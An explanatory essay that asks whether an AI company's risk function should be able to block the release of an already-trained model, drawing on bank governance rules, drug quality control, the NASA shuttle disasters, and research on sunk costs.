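# Should a company's risk function be able to block the release of an AI model it has already trained?

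## What does a company's risk function do, and what is being decided when an AI model is released?

A company's risk function is the unit that assesses and challenges the risks the company takes. It is independent of the teams that build and sell products, and its head is usually called the chief risk officer. Risk functions are common in finance and other industries where a bad decision can do great damage. The same practice might apply to companies that develop frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability of their time. After training a model at great expense, these companies must decide whether to release it, to whom and in what form. People disagree about whether the risk function should be able to stop a release, and the answer depends partly on what a risk function is for.

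### Managing risk across a company

Enterprise risk management means handling all of a company's risks through one process, so that managers can compare them and the board can see the total. The process has four steps. In the example used here for all four, a developer has a new model that writes software so well that criminals might use it to break into other people's computers.

The company first identifies the risk. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), which adapts methods from aviation and nuclear power, proposes that AI developers start with published catalogues of known risks. Red teams, people who probe a system for faults, would then search without a fixed list, because some hazards are unexpected. For example, a model that learned nothing dangerous in training may still help someone make a biological weapon if the user supplies the missing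 knowledge while using it.

Analysts then estimate the risk by breaking the path to harm into steps and judging the chance of each, given the ones before. Suppose the chance that a criminal group gets round the model's safeguards in a given year is 50%, the chance that it then finds a serious flaw in a target's software is 20%, and the chance that it exploits the flaw before anyone repairs it is 10%. The chance that all three happen is then 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 1% a year. These numbers are invented, and real ones are hard to get. Campos and colleagues suggest structured surveys of experts, who might say which hacking tasks a model would have to master before it raised a criminal group's chance of success by ten percentage points.

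The company then compares the estimate with its risk appetite, the amount and kinds of risk its board has decided to accept in pursuit of its aims. An appetite is often a general statement ("we accept commercial risk but very little risk to life"), so companies also set risk tolerances, which are specific limits on single risks. A good tolerance has a probability and a severity. In American aviation, the limit for a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing is less than one per billion flight hours, which Campos and colleagues convert to one in about 114,000 years of continuous flying. For AI, they would accept, as a stopgap, a numerical probability for a scenario described in words, such as a 10% yearly chance that someone uses a language model to damage critical infrastructure. In the long term, they would prefer to multiply probability by severity. This makes different kinds of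 risk comparable, but two risks can come to the same figure even though a board might reasonably accept one and refuse the other. For example, a 1% yearly chance of losing $500 million and a 50% yearly chance of losing $10 million both come to $5 million a year.

Last, the company treats the risk, which it can do in four ways. It can avoid the risk by dropping the product, reduce it (here by filtering requests that look like preparation for an attack), transfer it by buying insurance, or accept it. Insurance transfers only the financial cost and leaves the victims' computers just as exposed. The risk that remains after safeguards are in place is the residual risk, which the company should compare with its tolerance. If no available safeguard brings the residual risk under that limit, Campos and colleagues conclude that development must stop until one does.

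### The three lines model

Many companies use the three lines model to decide who takes these four steps. In this model, business teams own risks, the risk function challenges those teams, and internal audit checks both. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) describes how an AI company could adopt it.

In the hacking example, the first line is the product team that built the model. The team tests how well the model can attack software, installs the filters, and is responsible for the result. Schuett would give final responsibility to one senior executive, such as the head of technology or of research, because when people share responsibility, none of them tends to take it.

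The risk function is the second line. It helps the product team with methods and expertise, and it challenges the team's conclusions. For example, it asks whether the testers tried as hard as a determined criminal would, and whether a filter that stopped 99% of a test set would stop the same share of real attempts. It does not build the safeguards, and it has no sales target that depends on the answers.

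Internal audit, the third line, looks beyond the particular model to check whether the company followed its own procedures, including whether the risk function did its job. Auditors interview the research leads and sit in on meetings. They might also hire an outside red team to see what the first two lines missed.

The board of directors sits above all three and oversees the chief executive, whom it can replace. The product team and the risk function are both part of management and answer to the chief executive. The chief risk officer therefore needs a second reporting line, to the board's risk committee, a small group of directors who examine risk in more depth than the full board can. Internal audit reports to the board's audit committee. These direct lines exist because most directors work part-time and know mainly what executives tell them. Without one, a chief risk officer who thinks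 a launch is a mistake can object only to the chief executive, who may be the person most eager to launch.

When Schuett wrote, large technology companies already had risk teams and internal auditors, but these focused mostly on lawsuits and reputation. Smaller AI laboratories generally had neither. Schuett did not think a laboratory's technical safety or ethics team could take on the work of the second line, because such teams rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management. A safety team that designs a model's safeguards is doing first-line work, so someone else has to check it.

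In a 2015 survey that Schuett cites, 75% of some 14,500 internal audit professionals said their organisation followed the model. But popularity among auditors is weak evidence that it works, and Schuett found no good study of whether it reduces risk. Critics object that second-line staff grow too close to the people they check, lack the skill to challenge them, or see only what the first line chooses to show them. The last two objections are especially strong in AI, where the people who best understand a new AI model are usually the ones who made it.

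### What the company is deciding

By the time a company decides whether to release a model, it has already paid to train it. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, tracks the cost of the most expensive training run to date, using data from Epoch AI, a research group that studies the AI industry. As of July 2026, the record was in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. The estimate covers only electricity and a share of the hardware cost.

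It may also be too low. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, training costs rise 3.5-fold a year, which would multiply the cost of a training run by more than forty over three years. The database behind Poleg's chart covers only some models, so it could be missing a more expensive run. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, expected companies to spend close to a billion dollars on a single training run in 2024.

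The final training run is a small part of what a model costs to develop. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final runs of models it released. The rest went on experiments, synthetic training data and unreleased models. Final runs made up 23% of this kind of spending at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers. Shelving a trained model is therefore not unusual, and the company keeps what it learned from the experiments. Computing bills have since grown. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) puts Anthropic's bill for the first half of 2026 at $8.95 billion, with an estimated $5.93 billion or more going to training, research and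 the company's own use of its models. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts its total computing bill for the third quarter alone at nearly $10 billion.

Training a model produces a set of weights, the numbers the model has learned. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model. The release decision is more about how widely to share the model than whether to release it.

| Form of release | Who can use the model | What the company can still do afterwards |
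|---|---|---|
| No release | Nobody but the staff who test it | Anything, unless someone steals the weights |
| Internal use | The company's own staff and systems | Restrict or end the use |
| Limited release | Selected outside users | Monitor use and withdraw access |
| Hosted access | Customers, through the company's servers | Monitor, filter, limit or end use |
| Open-weight release | Anyone who downloads the weights | Nothing about the copies already downloaded |

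Even the top row carries some risk, because a thief who copies the weights gets everything an open-weight release would provide. Internal use may go on for months before outsiders hear of a model. During that time, the company is exposed to the model's mistakes, with no customers to notice them.

Limited release has become a prominent compromise between releasing a model to the public and withholding it. In April 2026 Anthropic judged its model Claude Mythos too dangerous for the public because of its skill at hacking, and gave it to roughly 50 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Big Technology's *Anthropic's Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI's Spud Next?* raised the possibility that the talk of danger was marketing, or cover for a shortage of the computing power needed to serve everyone. The article offers no proof of either, but the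 doubt is fair because outsiders can't tell from a limited release whether the company is being cautious or lacks computing power.

### Safety frameworks and the timing of tests

Most leading developers have set out how they will approach release decisions in a safety framework, a published policy on severe risks that states what the developer tests for and what safeguards it then requires. The first appeared in September 2023, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 sixteen companies promised to publish one. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that helped originate the idea, lists twelve companies that had published one by December 2025. The frameworks were voluntary at first, but California now requires large developers to publish one and comply with it.

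Most frameworks centre on capability thresholds, which describe what a model would have to be able to do before the company owed the public stronger protection. One of Anthropic's thresholds, in the version METR examined, is the ability to significantly help people with only a basic technical education make and use weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI's framework has two levels, "High" and "Critical". A "High" model could significantly widen existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A "Critical" model could open a new route to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place even during development. Nine of the twelve frameworks state conditions for halting a release, and eight state conditions for halting development.

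A capability threshold describes what a model can do, while a risk tolerance limits how much harm the company will risk once its safeguards are working. A model can cross a threshold and still be fit for release if the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's test is whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Someone has to judge what is sufficient, because measurements alone can't determine it.

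According to METR, developers typically run the tests that inform this judgement during training, before release and again afterwards. Campos and colleagues would start earlier, in the planning stage. Scaling laws, which link computing power to a model's performance, let a developer predict which thresholds its next model is likely to cross, so it can set its tolerances and begin building safeguards before the final training run. Starting early helps because strong security takes a long time to build, and because a developer is less likely to loosen a limit to meet a launch date if it set the limit before choosing the date. Testing continues after release because users can connect a model to new tools, which may improve its abilities without further training.

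Early risk work reduces what the final review must cover but cannot replace it. Predictions from scaling laws can be wrong, and red teams may find something in the finished model that nobody thought to look for. A serious objection can therefore first arise when the product is ready and the company has already spent the money.

### Assessing, objecting and deciding

When a company announces that a model has passed its safety review, it may not distinguish between who assessed the risk, who could have objected, and who decided whether to release the model.

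Assessment means finding out what risks a model poses. The product team does much of this work, the risk function tests its findings, and outside specialists may contribute. Taking part doesn't imply a say in whether the model is released. For example, a contractor can report that a model's filters fail and not be consulted before the company releases it.

The right to object can belong to people who did not assess the model, such as an engineer who reports a worry through a confidential channel. The important question is how much force an objection has. The weakest kind is advice, which the executive in charge may read and set aside. An objection has more force if the executive must answer it in writing, and more still if the objector can bypass the chief executive and take it to the board.

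In the standard theory, as Campos and colleagues describe it, the senior managers who own the risk make the decision, and the board oversees them. The chief risk officer runs the process and challenges those managers but must not make risk decisions, since a person who has made a decision is badly placed to challenge it. Schuett makes the same distinction for a company's lawyers, who count as second line only while they advise and have no power to decide.

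A veto is the power to stop a decision, subject to any right of appeal to a higher body. It fits this scheme awkwardly. A chief risk officer with a veto cannot launch a model, set its price or choose between hosted access and open weights, but the executive who can do those things needs the officer's consent or, if appeals are allowed, the board's approval.

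## Can the risk function of an ordinary company stop a finished product?

The answer depends on the industry. In a drug company, an independent quality department can reject a finished batch of pills, and the company is then not allowed to sell it. In a bank, the chief risk officer can object to a new product but can veto it only if the bank has chosen to grant that power. In spaceflight, managers overruled engineers before a fatal accident in 1986, and NASA, the American space agency, gave its engineers firm powers only after a second disaster in 2003.

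### Banks

Guidelines from the European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU agency that sets common standards for banks, describe the risk function's role in a product launch in some detail. The current text dates from 2021, and the EBA's *Consultation Paper on Draft revised Guidelines on internal governance under Directive 2013/36/EU* (2025) reprints it with proposed changes marked.

Under the guidelines, every bank should have a new product approval policy that covers new products, services and markets, as well as significant changes to existing ones. The policy must define "new product" and "significant change", which makes it harder for a team to avoid a review by calling its product an update. It also lists what the bank must consider before it decides, including the law, pricing, the effect on the bank's risks and profits, and whether the bank has the staff and tools to monitor the product.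 The rule closest to an automatic stop is that the bank should not begin a new activity until it has the resources to understand and manage the risks.

The risk function takes part in the approval. It assesses the new product's risks under a variety of scenarios, looks for gaps in the bank's controls, and judges whether the bank could manage the risks. It can also insist that a change to an existing product go through the full process. The compliance function, which checks that the bank obeys the law, writes its own opinion. If the change is material, the risk function reports its findings directly to the management body before anyone decides. "Management body" is the EBA's term for the executives who run the bank and the directors who oversee them, whether they sit on one board or two.

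Even when the risk function takes part in the approval, accountability for the result stays with the business units and ultimately with the management body, as in the standard theory.

The European Banking Authority (EBA) says the head of a bank's risk function should be able to challenge management's decisions, and the bank should formally record the grounds for any objection. A bank can also choose to grant the risk head a veto, in which case it should specify which decisions the veto covers, how the business can appeal, and how the management body will be involved. The EBA provides for a veto only over decisions made below the management body, such as making a loan or an investment, or setting a limit. A risk head with this veto could block a large loan that a lending team wanted to make, but not a product launch that the bank's top executives had approved.

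Even if the risk head has no veto, the bank should have a stricter approval process for any decision the risk head has opposed. The EBA does not say what makes a process stricter. One bank might send the decision to a higher committee and require a written answer to each objection, while another might ask for one more signature, which would make a negative opinion only a small obstacle for the business.

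Much therefore depends on how safely the risk head can object. Under the guidelines, the risk head can go directly to the directors who oversee management, and the bank needs those directors' approval to remove the risk head. Large banks must also tell the regulator the main reasons for a removal. Risk staff's pay should not depend on the performance of the activities they monitor. An executive can still override someone with these protections, but can't easily do so in private.

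The EBA has recently been revising these rules. Its draft (EBA, 2025) strengthened the independence of risk heads and left the paragraphs on objections and vetoes unchanged. The EBA took comments from 7 August to 7 November 2025, and only on the proposed changes. The revision is now final, according to *European Banking Authority Publishes Final Revised Guidelines On Internal Governance* (2026), a November 2026 summary by the law firm A&O Shearman. The new guidelines replace the 2021 text and apply from two months after the EBA publishes them in all EU languages. They are not legally binding, though banks are supposed to make every effort to comply. A&O Shearman's list of key changes covers matters such as written statements of executives' duties, conflicts of interest and the EU branches of foreign banks. It does not include the veto, so that rule has probably survived.

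American regulators have separate guidance on models, in the older sense of quantitative methods such as a formula that estimates whether a borrower will repay. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other agencies in April as letter SR 26-2, replaced SR 11-7, a well-known letter of 2011. The guidance recommends "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by experts who are independent enough to be objective and have enough standing in the bank to bring about changes, but it does not call for them to have a veto.

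Under Federal Reserve guidance, a bank would generally validate a model, or check that it works as intended, before first using it. The Federal Reserve allows exceptions, for example when the business need is urgent. The bank should then explain the model's limitations to the people concerned, and it might restrict the model's use or watch it more closely. The guidance is not enforceable, and supervisors will not criticize a bank just for ignoring it, but they can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

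SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, which produces text, images or software, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. The stated reason is that both are new and changing quickly. A bank that uses a frontier model to answer customers' letters must therefore rely on its general risk practices. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced in a bulletin on the same guidance, *Model Risk Management* (2026), that the agencies would soon ask for information on how banks use AI, including generative and agentic AI.

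An AI developer that copied American banks' model rules would be adopting rules that the regulators have declined to apply to its own product. The rules also define model risk by its financial consequences. They were designed for a bank that might lose money by trusting a bad formula, but the worst harm from a frontier model might fall on people who have never dealt with its developer.

### Drug makers

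Drug companies work under much firmer rules. In the United States, regulation 21 CFR 211.22 requires every drug manufacturer to have a quality control unit with the authority to approve or reject finished drugs, as well as their ingredients, packaging and labels. The unit also reviews production records for errors. Suppose a factory makes a batch of 500,000 tablets that should each contain 10 milligrams of the active ingredient, and laboratory tests find that many contain only 8. The quality control unit must reject the batch. The company may reprocess the tablets if possible, but can sell them only if they then meet the standard.

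Under American law, a drug that a company makes in breach of these manufacturing rules counts as adulterated and is illegal to sell. The board has no power to approve the sale, even if the sales director argues that the batch was expensive or that customers are waiting.

The European Union gives the same kind of power to a named individual. Under Directive 2001/83/EC, a drug manufacturer must have at least one Qualified Person, an expert with a relevant degree and practical experience. The company can't release a batch until the Qualified Person certifies that the company made and checked it according to the law and the terms of the drug's approval. The company could dismiss a Qualified Person who refused, but it would then need to find another who was willing to certify the batch. Anyone who certifies a batch carelessly puts their career at risk, because national authorities can suspend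 a Qualified Person who neglects these duties.

The job involves some judgement. If something unexpected happens during manufacturing, such as a machine briefly running too hot, EU guidance lets the Qualified Person consider certifying the batch, but only if the finished medicine still meets its registered specifications.

This veto is strong, but it covers a narrow question. Regulators, not the quality unit or the Qualified Person, decide whether a drug's benefits justify its side effects. They do this earlier, when they approve the drug for sale, using evidence from clinical trials. Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. No batch test would have caught that risk, because even a perfectly made batch carried it.

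The veto also depends on honest data, because a quality unit that receives false test results, or helps produce them, may approve a batch it should reject. In 2013 the American arm of Ranbaxy, an Indian drug maker, pleaded guilty to selling adulterated drugs and making false statements to the regulator, and agreed to pay $500 million.

### Spaceflight

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets that rubber rings were supposed to seal. Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, had discussed this danger with NASA by telephone the evening before. The forecast was for unusually cold weather, and Thiokol's engineers feared that cold rubber would seal too slowly. They advised against launching if the rings were colder than 53°F (12°C), their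 lowest temperature at any earlier launch.

NASA's booster managers disputed the evidence. One of them, Lawrence Mulloy, objected to setting a new launch condition the night before a launch. Another, George Hardy, said that Thiokol's recommendation appalled him but that he would not launch against it, so the recommendation was close to a veto in practice.

Thiokol then asked for a break to talk privately, and it lasted about half an hour. A senior executive told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the final decision without the engineers who had objected, and Thiokol told NASA that it now supported a launch. The presidential commission that investigated the accident concluded that Thiokol's management had changed its position at NASA's urging, against the views of its own engineers, to accommodate a major customer. The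 NASA officials who gave final approval for the launch did not know that the engineers still objected, or that Thiokol had at first advised against it.

The formal right to say no was not enough because it belonged to the company, and the engineers' own managers could decide for them. Engineers also later testified that they were used to having to prove a launch was safe, but this time felt they had to prove it was unsafe. They could not prove that, because nobody had flown a shuttle in such cold.

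NASA created a new safety office after the accident, but in February 2003 a second shuttle, Columbia, broke up on its return to Earth, killing another seven people. Insulating foam had struck its wing during launch. Engineers had asked for pictures of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not obtain them. The board that investigated the loss of Columbia recommended an independent technical authority that would be responsible for the shuttle's technical standards but not for cost or schedule. Only this authority could grant exceptions to the standards, and NASA headquarters would fund it directly.

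NASA has since divided this authority between engineering, safety and medical officers. A programme manager who wants an exception to a standard needs the agreement of the officer responsible for it. If they disagree, the dispute goes up both chains of command, if necessary to the head of the agency. For risks to human life, the manager has to formally accept the risk, the responsible officer has to agree that it is acceptable, and the people exposed to it, or their representatives, have to consent. Few companies ask for such consent, and an AI developer could hardly get it from everyone a model might harm.

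In an early test in June 2006, NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery because foam might still break off parts of the fuel tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, decided to launch anyway. Neither official pressed the objection, since the crew could take shelter in the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery flew in July and returned safely. Its safe return does not prove that Griffin was right, since shuttles had flown 24 times before Challenger was lost, several times with damaged seals. But the process had worked better than in 1986, because the person who made the decision knew who objected and why.

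### Why some vetoes are firmer than others

A veto seems hardest to override when the standard was set before the product was made. For example, a drug company's quality unit can measure whether a tablet contains the specified dose, and another laboratory can repeat the measurement. A manager who wants to sell a batch that fails has to argue that the measurement is wrong, not just that the company should take a chance.

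Many of a bank's decisions have no such standard. Whether to offer a new kind of mortgage depends on how much profit would justify the risk, and reasonable people can disagree about that even when they accept the same forecasts. A risk head with an absolute veto over the mortgage would be deciding the bank's strategy without having to answer for its profits. It makes sense that the EBA keeps the veto optional and confines it to lower-level decisions. The risk function has a stronger case for blocking a proposal when it finds that the proposal would break a limit the board has already set, because it is then enforcing the board's own decision.

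The night before Challenger launched, engineers argued for a minimum launch temperature of 53°F. NASA had not adopted that limit as a launch condition, so Mulloy could treat it as a proposal and argue against it. If NASA had written the limit into its launch rules a year earlier, a manager would have needed a formal exception to launch below it, and the engineers would not have had to win an argument in one evening. Even then, someone might have granted the exception too easily, which is why the Columbia investigators wanted to take the power to grant exceptions away from the people responsible for the schedule.

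Three industries are a small sample, and they differ in other ways. A company that rejects a batch loses only that batch, but blocking a new product may waste years of work. The law also backs a drug maker's quality unit, while a bank's risk function has a veto only if the bank grants it one. Fixed standards are probably not the whole explanation, though they make it easier for the law to support a veto, because a court can more easily check whether a batch met its specification than whether a product was worth the risk.

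A decision to release an AI model involves questions of both fact and judgement. It is a matter of record whether the developer ran every test its safety framework requires and installed the security measures it promised. Whether the residual risk is worth accepting is a judgement, but it becomes closer to a factual question if the board has set a numerical tolerance and people can agree on how to estimate the risk.

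### Taking an imaginary model through a bank's process

Suppose an AI developer adopts the European banks' process. It has just trained a model that is very good at finding flaws in software, and it wants to offer hosted access to the public. All the numbers that follow are invented.

Before the training run starts, the board has approved a policy on new products. The policy defines any new model as a new product and lists the changes to an existing model that need a full review, such as connecting it to new tools or publishing its weights. The board has also set a tolerance of no more than a 1% chance a year that criminals use the model in an attack that does over $100 million of damage.

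The product team writes the launch proposal, which describes the model, the customers, the price and the safeguards, and names the executive responsible for the launch. The proposal also estimates the risk, using the same three steps as the earlier hacking example. The team puts the chance that a criminal group gets round the safeguards within a year at 40%, the chance that it then finds a serious flaw at 20%, and the chance that it then exploits the flaw on this scale at 10%. Multiplying these gives 0.8%, which is just within the tolerance.

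The compliance function writes a separate opinion on whether the launch would be legal. Among other things, it checks that the company has followed its published safety framework, as California law requires. It finds no problem.

To write its assessment, the risk function then hires an outside red team, which gets round the safeguards in four days. It can use this result but should not rely on it alone, because the EBA holds each bank responsible for assessing its own risks. The risk function's staff repeat the attack and conclude that the chance of a criminal group succeeding within a year is closer to 90%. They accept the product team's other two figures, so the new estimate is 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 1.8%, almost twice the tolerance.

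The assessment also covers whether the company could manage the model after release. The product team expects the monitoring system to flag 3,000 suspicious accounts a day, and the company has six people to review them. Under the bank process, the launch should wait until the company has enough reviewers. This objection is easy to settle because the company can hire more people or automate part of the work, and anyone can check whether it has. The disagreement between 40% and 90% is much harder to settle because nobody knows how much effort real criminals will make. The risk function therefore also explains its reasoning in words and states which assumptions would change its answer.

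The chief risk officer gives a negative opinion, and the company records the reasons for it. The next step depends on who was due to make the decision.

| Who decides on the launch | Effect of the negative opinion | Who has the last word |
|---|---|---|
| The head of product, where the company has granted a veto | The launch stops unless the head of product appeals | Whoever hears the appeal under the company's rules |
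| The head of product, where there is no veto | The proposal enters the stricter approval process | Whoever that process names |
| The chief executive and other top executives | The proposal enters the stricter process, and the chief risk officer can go to the directors who oversee them | The executives, unless the directors step in |
| The full board | The directors have the objection in front of them when they vote | The board |

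The chief executive would probably want to decide personally whether to release a frontier model. In a bank, that would put the launch beyond the kind of veto the EBA describes, which is limited to lower-level decisions. Such a veto could stop a minor product update but not the company's most important launch of the year. A developer that wanted the veto to cover major launches would have to go further than the European guidelines do.

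Under this company's stricter process, the product team must answer each objection in writing, and the case goes to the full board. The product team replies that the red team knew how the safeguards worked and that most criminals would not. The chief risk officer answers that one group could discover the method and publish it, and then everyone would know it. The directors now have three realistic choices.

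They could refuse the launch until the safeguards improve. They could approve a limited release to 50 companies that defend computer systems. The risk function estimates that this would cut the chance of criminals getting access and defeating the safeguards to 10%, which would lower the total risk to 0.2%. Or they could raise the tolerance to 2% and approve the public launch as planned.

The EBA's process does not clearly forbid the last choice, although it looks like cheating. A bank should ensure that new products are consistent with its risk appetite and limits, "or that necessary revisions are made". The wording leaves open whether the bank should revise the product or the limit. A board may have good reasons to change a limit, for example if it learns that the old one rested on a mistake. But a board that moved the limit to just above the latest estimate in the week of a launch would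 find the change hard to defend to a supervisor who later reviewed it.

Suppose the board chooses the limited release. The executive named in the proposal remains responsible for the launch, and the chief risk officer's objection to a public release stays on record. The risk function compares its estimates with what happens. If the 50 companies' security teams can't get round the safeguards after months of trying, the 90% estimate was probably too high, and the product team can use that result in its next proposal. If one of the companies lets an intruder use its account, the chief risk officer should tell the business and the board how far the risk exceeds the tolerance and recommend a remedy, such as suspending access. Internal audit separately checks that everyone followed the policy.

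Six months later, the product team wants to connect the model to a tool that scans whole networks for weaknesses. The team calls this an update, but the risk function can require the change to go through the full process, and the team then has to write a new proposal.

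## How should past spending, future profit and harm to others count in the decision?

The board in the imaginary launch weighed risks and safeguards, but nobody mentioned the cost of training the model. At a real company someone probably would, since training can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Economists would tell the directors to ignore that cost and consider only future gains and losses. Weighing future losses is harder than it sounds, because much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people outside the company and might never appear in its accounts.

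### Why the training bill should not count

A sunk cost is money that has been spent and can't be recovered. If a company has paid $2 billion to train a model, that money is gone whether or not it releases the model, so the cost can't make one option better than another.

Suppose the company can release this $2 billion model now and earn $3 billion, with a 2% chance of an incident that would cost the company $60 billion in damages and lost business. The expected loss is $1.2 billion, which leaves $1.8 billion. If the company instead waits three months to improve its safeguards, it loses some customers to rivals and earns $2.4 billion. The safeguards cost $0.1 billion and cut the chance of an incident to 0.4%, for an expected loss of $0.24 billion. Waiting therefore leaves $2.06 billion, while shelving the model earns nothing.

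| Option (invented figures, in billions of dollars) | Earnings | Safeguards | Expected loss | Net result | Net result after subtracting the training bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 3.0 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.8 | −0.2 |
| Wait three months | 2.4 | 0.1 | 0.24 | 2.06 | 0.06 |
| Shelve | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2.0 |

Waiting beats releasing now by $0.26 billion in both of the last two columns. Shelving comes last only because the company would give up future profit. The final column makes shelving look disastrous, and a director might argue from it that the company cannot afford to throw away a $2 billion model. But if the chance of an incident were 6% with or without the new safeguards, releasing the model now or after waiting would lose money on average, and the company should shelve it however much it had cost.

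The decision depends heavily on the 2% estimate. If p is the chance of an incident on immediate release, releasing now is worth 3.0 − 60p, which exceeds the 2.06 from waiting only when p is below about 1.6%. Two teams that put the chance at 1% and 2% would therefore give the board opposite advice. Releasing too early is also likely to be a more expensive mistake than waiting unnecessarily. If the company waits and the model was safe all along, it loses at most $0.7 billion ($0.6 billion in earnings and $0.1 billion in safeguards). If it releases at once and the true chance was 4%, it loses $1.46 billion on average compared with waiting.

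The company should have weighed the $2 billion before training, when it could still have chosen not to spend it. If it had foreseen the three-month delay, it would have expected to make only $0.06 billion from the whole project and might not have started. It could also have begun work on the safeguards earlier, as Campos and colleagues recommend. If the safeguards had been ready when training ended, the company would have earned the full $3.0 billion at the lower risk, for a net result of $2.66 billion before training costs.

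### What waiting is worth

Waiting can be worthwhile even if it doesn't make the model safer. Suppose the 2% is an average of two possibilities: the company's experts think there is an 80% chance that the model is fairly safe, with a 0.5% chance of an incident, and a 20% chance that it has a hidden flaw, with an 8% chance of an incident. They could find out which is true by testing for another month, at a cost of $0.2 billion in lost earnings.

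If the tests find no flaw, the company releases the model and earns $2.8 billion. Subtracting an expected loss of $0.3 billion leaves $2.5 billion. If the tests find the flaw, the expected loss from a release is $4.8 billion, far more than the $2.8 billion in earnings, so the company shelves the model and makes nothing. There is an 80% chance that the tests find no flaw, so testing first is worth an average of 0.8 × $2.5 billion, or $2.0 billion, compared with $1.8 billion for releasing at once.

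The tests are worth running only because the company is prepared to act on the results. If it were going to release the model regardless, it would make $1.6 billion on average and the month of testing would be wasted. This is an argument for giving someone the power to stop a release, or at least for deciding in advance what the company will do after a bad result.

Sometimes a company can learn the same things from a limited release without giving up all its earnings in the meantime. That works only if it can withdraw the model, which it can't do once it has published the weights.

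### Do people ignore sunk costs?

Many people let past spending influence their decisions, at least in questions about imaginary money. Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, asked students to imagine running an airline company that had spent $10 million developing a plane invisible to radar. With the project 90% complete, a competitor began selling a faster and cheaper plane that did the same thing. Of 48 students, 41 chose to spend the remaining money and finish the plane. Other students were given the same choice of plane and the same competitor, but were told the company had not yet spent anything on the project. Only 10 of 60 wanted to build it.

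Past spending also seemed to affect the students' forecasts. When Arkes and Blumer asked new groups to rate the plane's chance of financial success from 0 to 100, those who had already spent the money averaged 41, and those who had not averaged 34. This could be a serious problem for a release decision, because a board can correctly exclude the training cost and still make the wrong decision if the people who spent the money have unintentionally given it optimistic estimates of the risk.

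A course in economics did not help students ignore sunk costs. In another question, students imagined they had bought a $100 ski trip and a $50 ski trip for the same weekend and expected to enjoy the cheaper one more. About a third of economics students chose the expensive trip, even though their textbook and lectures had covered sunk costs that semester. Psychology students who had never studied economics chose it about as often.

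Arkes and Blumer thought people carry on because stopping would mean admitting they had wasted money. They also pointed out that people often gamble to avoid a certain loss. The second explanation fits the release of an AI model better than the plane story does. A finished model usually needs little further spending and may well be profitable, so the temptation is to accept too much risk to avoid writing off $2 billion.

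Some people have deliberately exploited the reluctance to abandon a project after spending heavily on it. Arkes and Blumer quote a nuclear industry executive who wanted to start building new plants before opponents could challenge their licences, reasoning that no one would stop a project with so much steel and concrete in the ground. A product team that brings in the risk function only after the final training run gets a similar advantage, whether or not it means to.

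Later experiments have found weaker effects. Arkes and Blumer had also sold theatre season tickets at random discounts. Customers who paid full price used more tickets in the first half of the season (4.1 on average, against 3.3 for each discounted group), but not in the second. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Ichiba and Stalinski (2025), in *To the Depths of the Sunk Cost*, object that the higher price may have suggested better plays. To avoid this, they told 1,806 online participants the possible prices of a ticket to a paid counting task before anyone bought one, and then set each person's price at random. Paying $2 more kept people at the task for only about a minute longer, when the average was 14 minutes. In a second experiment, on YouTube, making people sit through more of an advertisement had no overall effect on how long they watched the video.

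Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2020), in *Sunk cost in investment decisions*, found no standard sunk cost effect when participants decided whether to invest more in a project they had already begun. If anything, people who had invested more were less willing to continue. Hamzagic, Derksen and colleagues (2020), in *Harm to others reduces the sunk-cost effect*, found that the effect shrinks when continuing would hurt someone else. That is mildly reassuring about AI releases, though the victims of a future cyberattack are less vivid than a person described in a short vignette.

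None of these participants was running a company. The best evidence on people who do comes from *In Too Deep* (Guenzel, 2025), a study of American companies that bought other companies with their own shares. In some of these deals the buyer promised a fixed number of shares, so a rise in the stock market between the agreement and the completion made the purchase more expensive by luck. The extra cost was unrelated to the quality of the business, yet buyers who had been unlucky were slower to sell it later. The rate of sales was 8% to 9% lower for price changes at the 75th percentile than for those at the 25th.

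Guenzel checked whether market movements might explain the result in some other way. Movements that could not change the price, because the deal had already closed or had fixed the price in dollars, did not predict later sales. The effect was also 30% to 50% smaller once the chief executive who made the purchase had left. The 8% to 9% difference is modest, but much of it seems to come from the person who made the original decision. That is a reason for an AI company to give people who did not order the training run some say over a release. A chief risk officer who took no part in that decision has less to be embarrassed about if the company shelves the model.

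McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010) challenge the textbook rule that decisions should ignore past spending. In *Do Sunk Costs Matter?*, they argue that it is often rational to consider past spending because it carries information, because it affects reputation, or because money and time are limited.

All three reasons could apply to an AI model. A large training bill may be a sign that well-informed people expected the model to be good, although it adds little information once the company has tested the model. A laboratory that often abandons its projects may find it harder to recruit researchers. A company that has spent nearly all its cash on training may not be able to go three months without revenue. If waiting forced the company in the example to borrow at an extra cost of $0.3 billion, waiting would be worth $1.76 billion, slightly less than releasing now.

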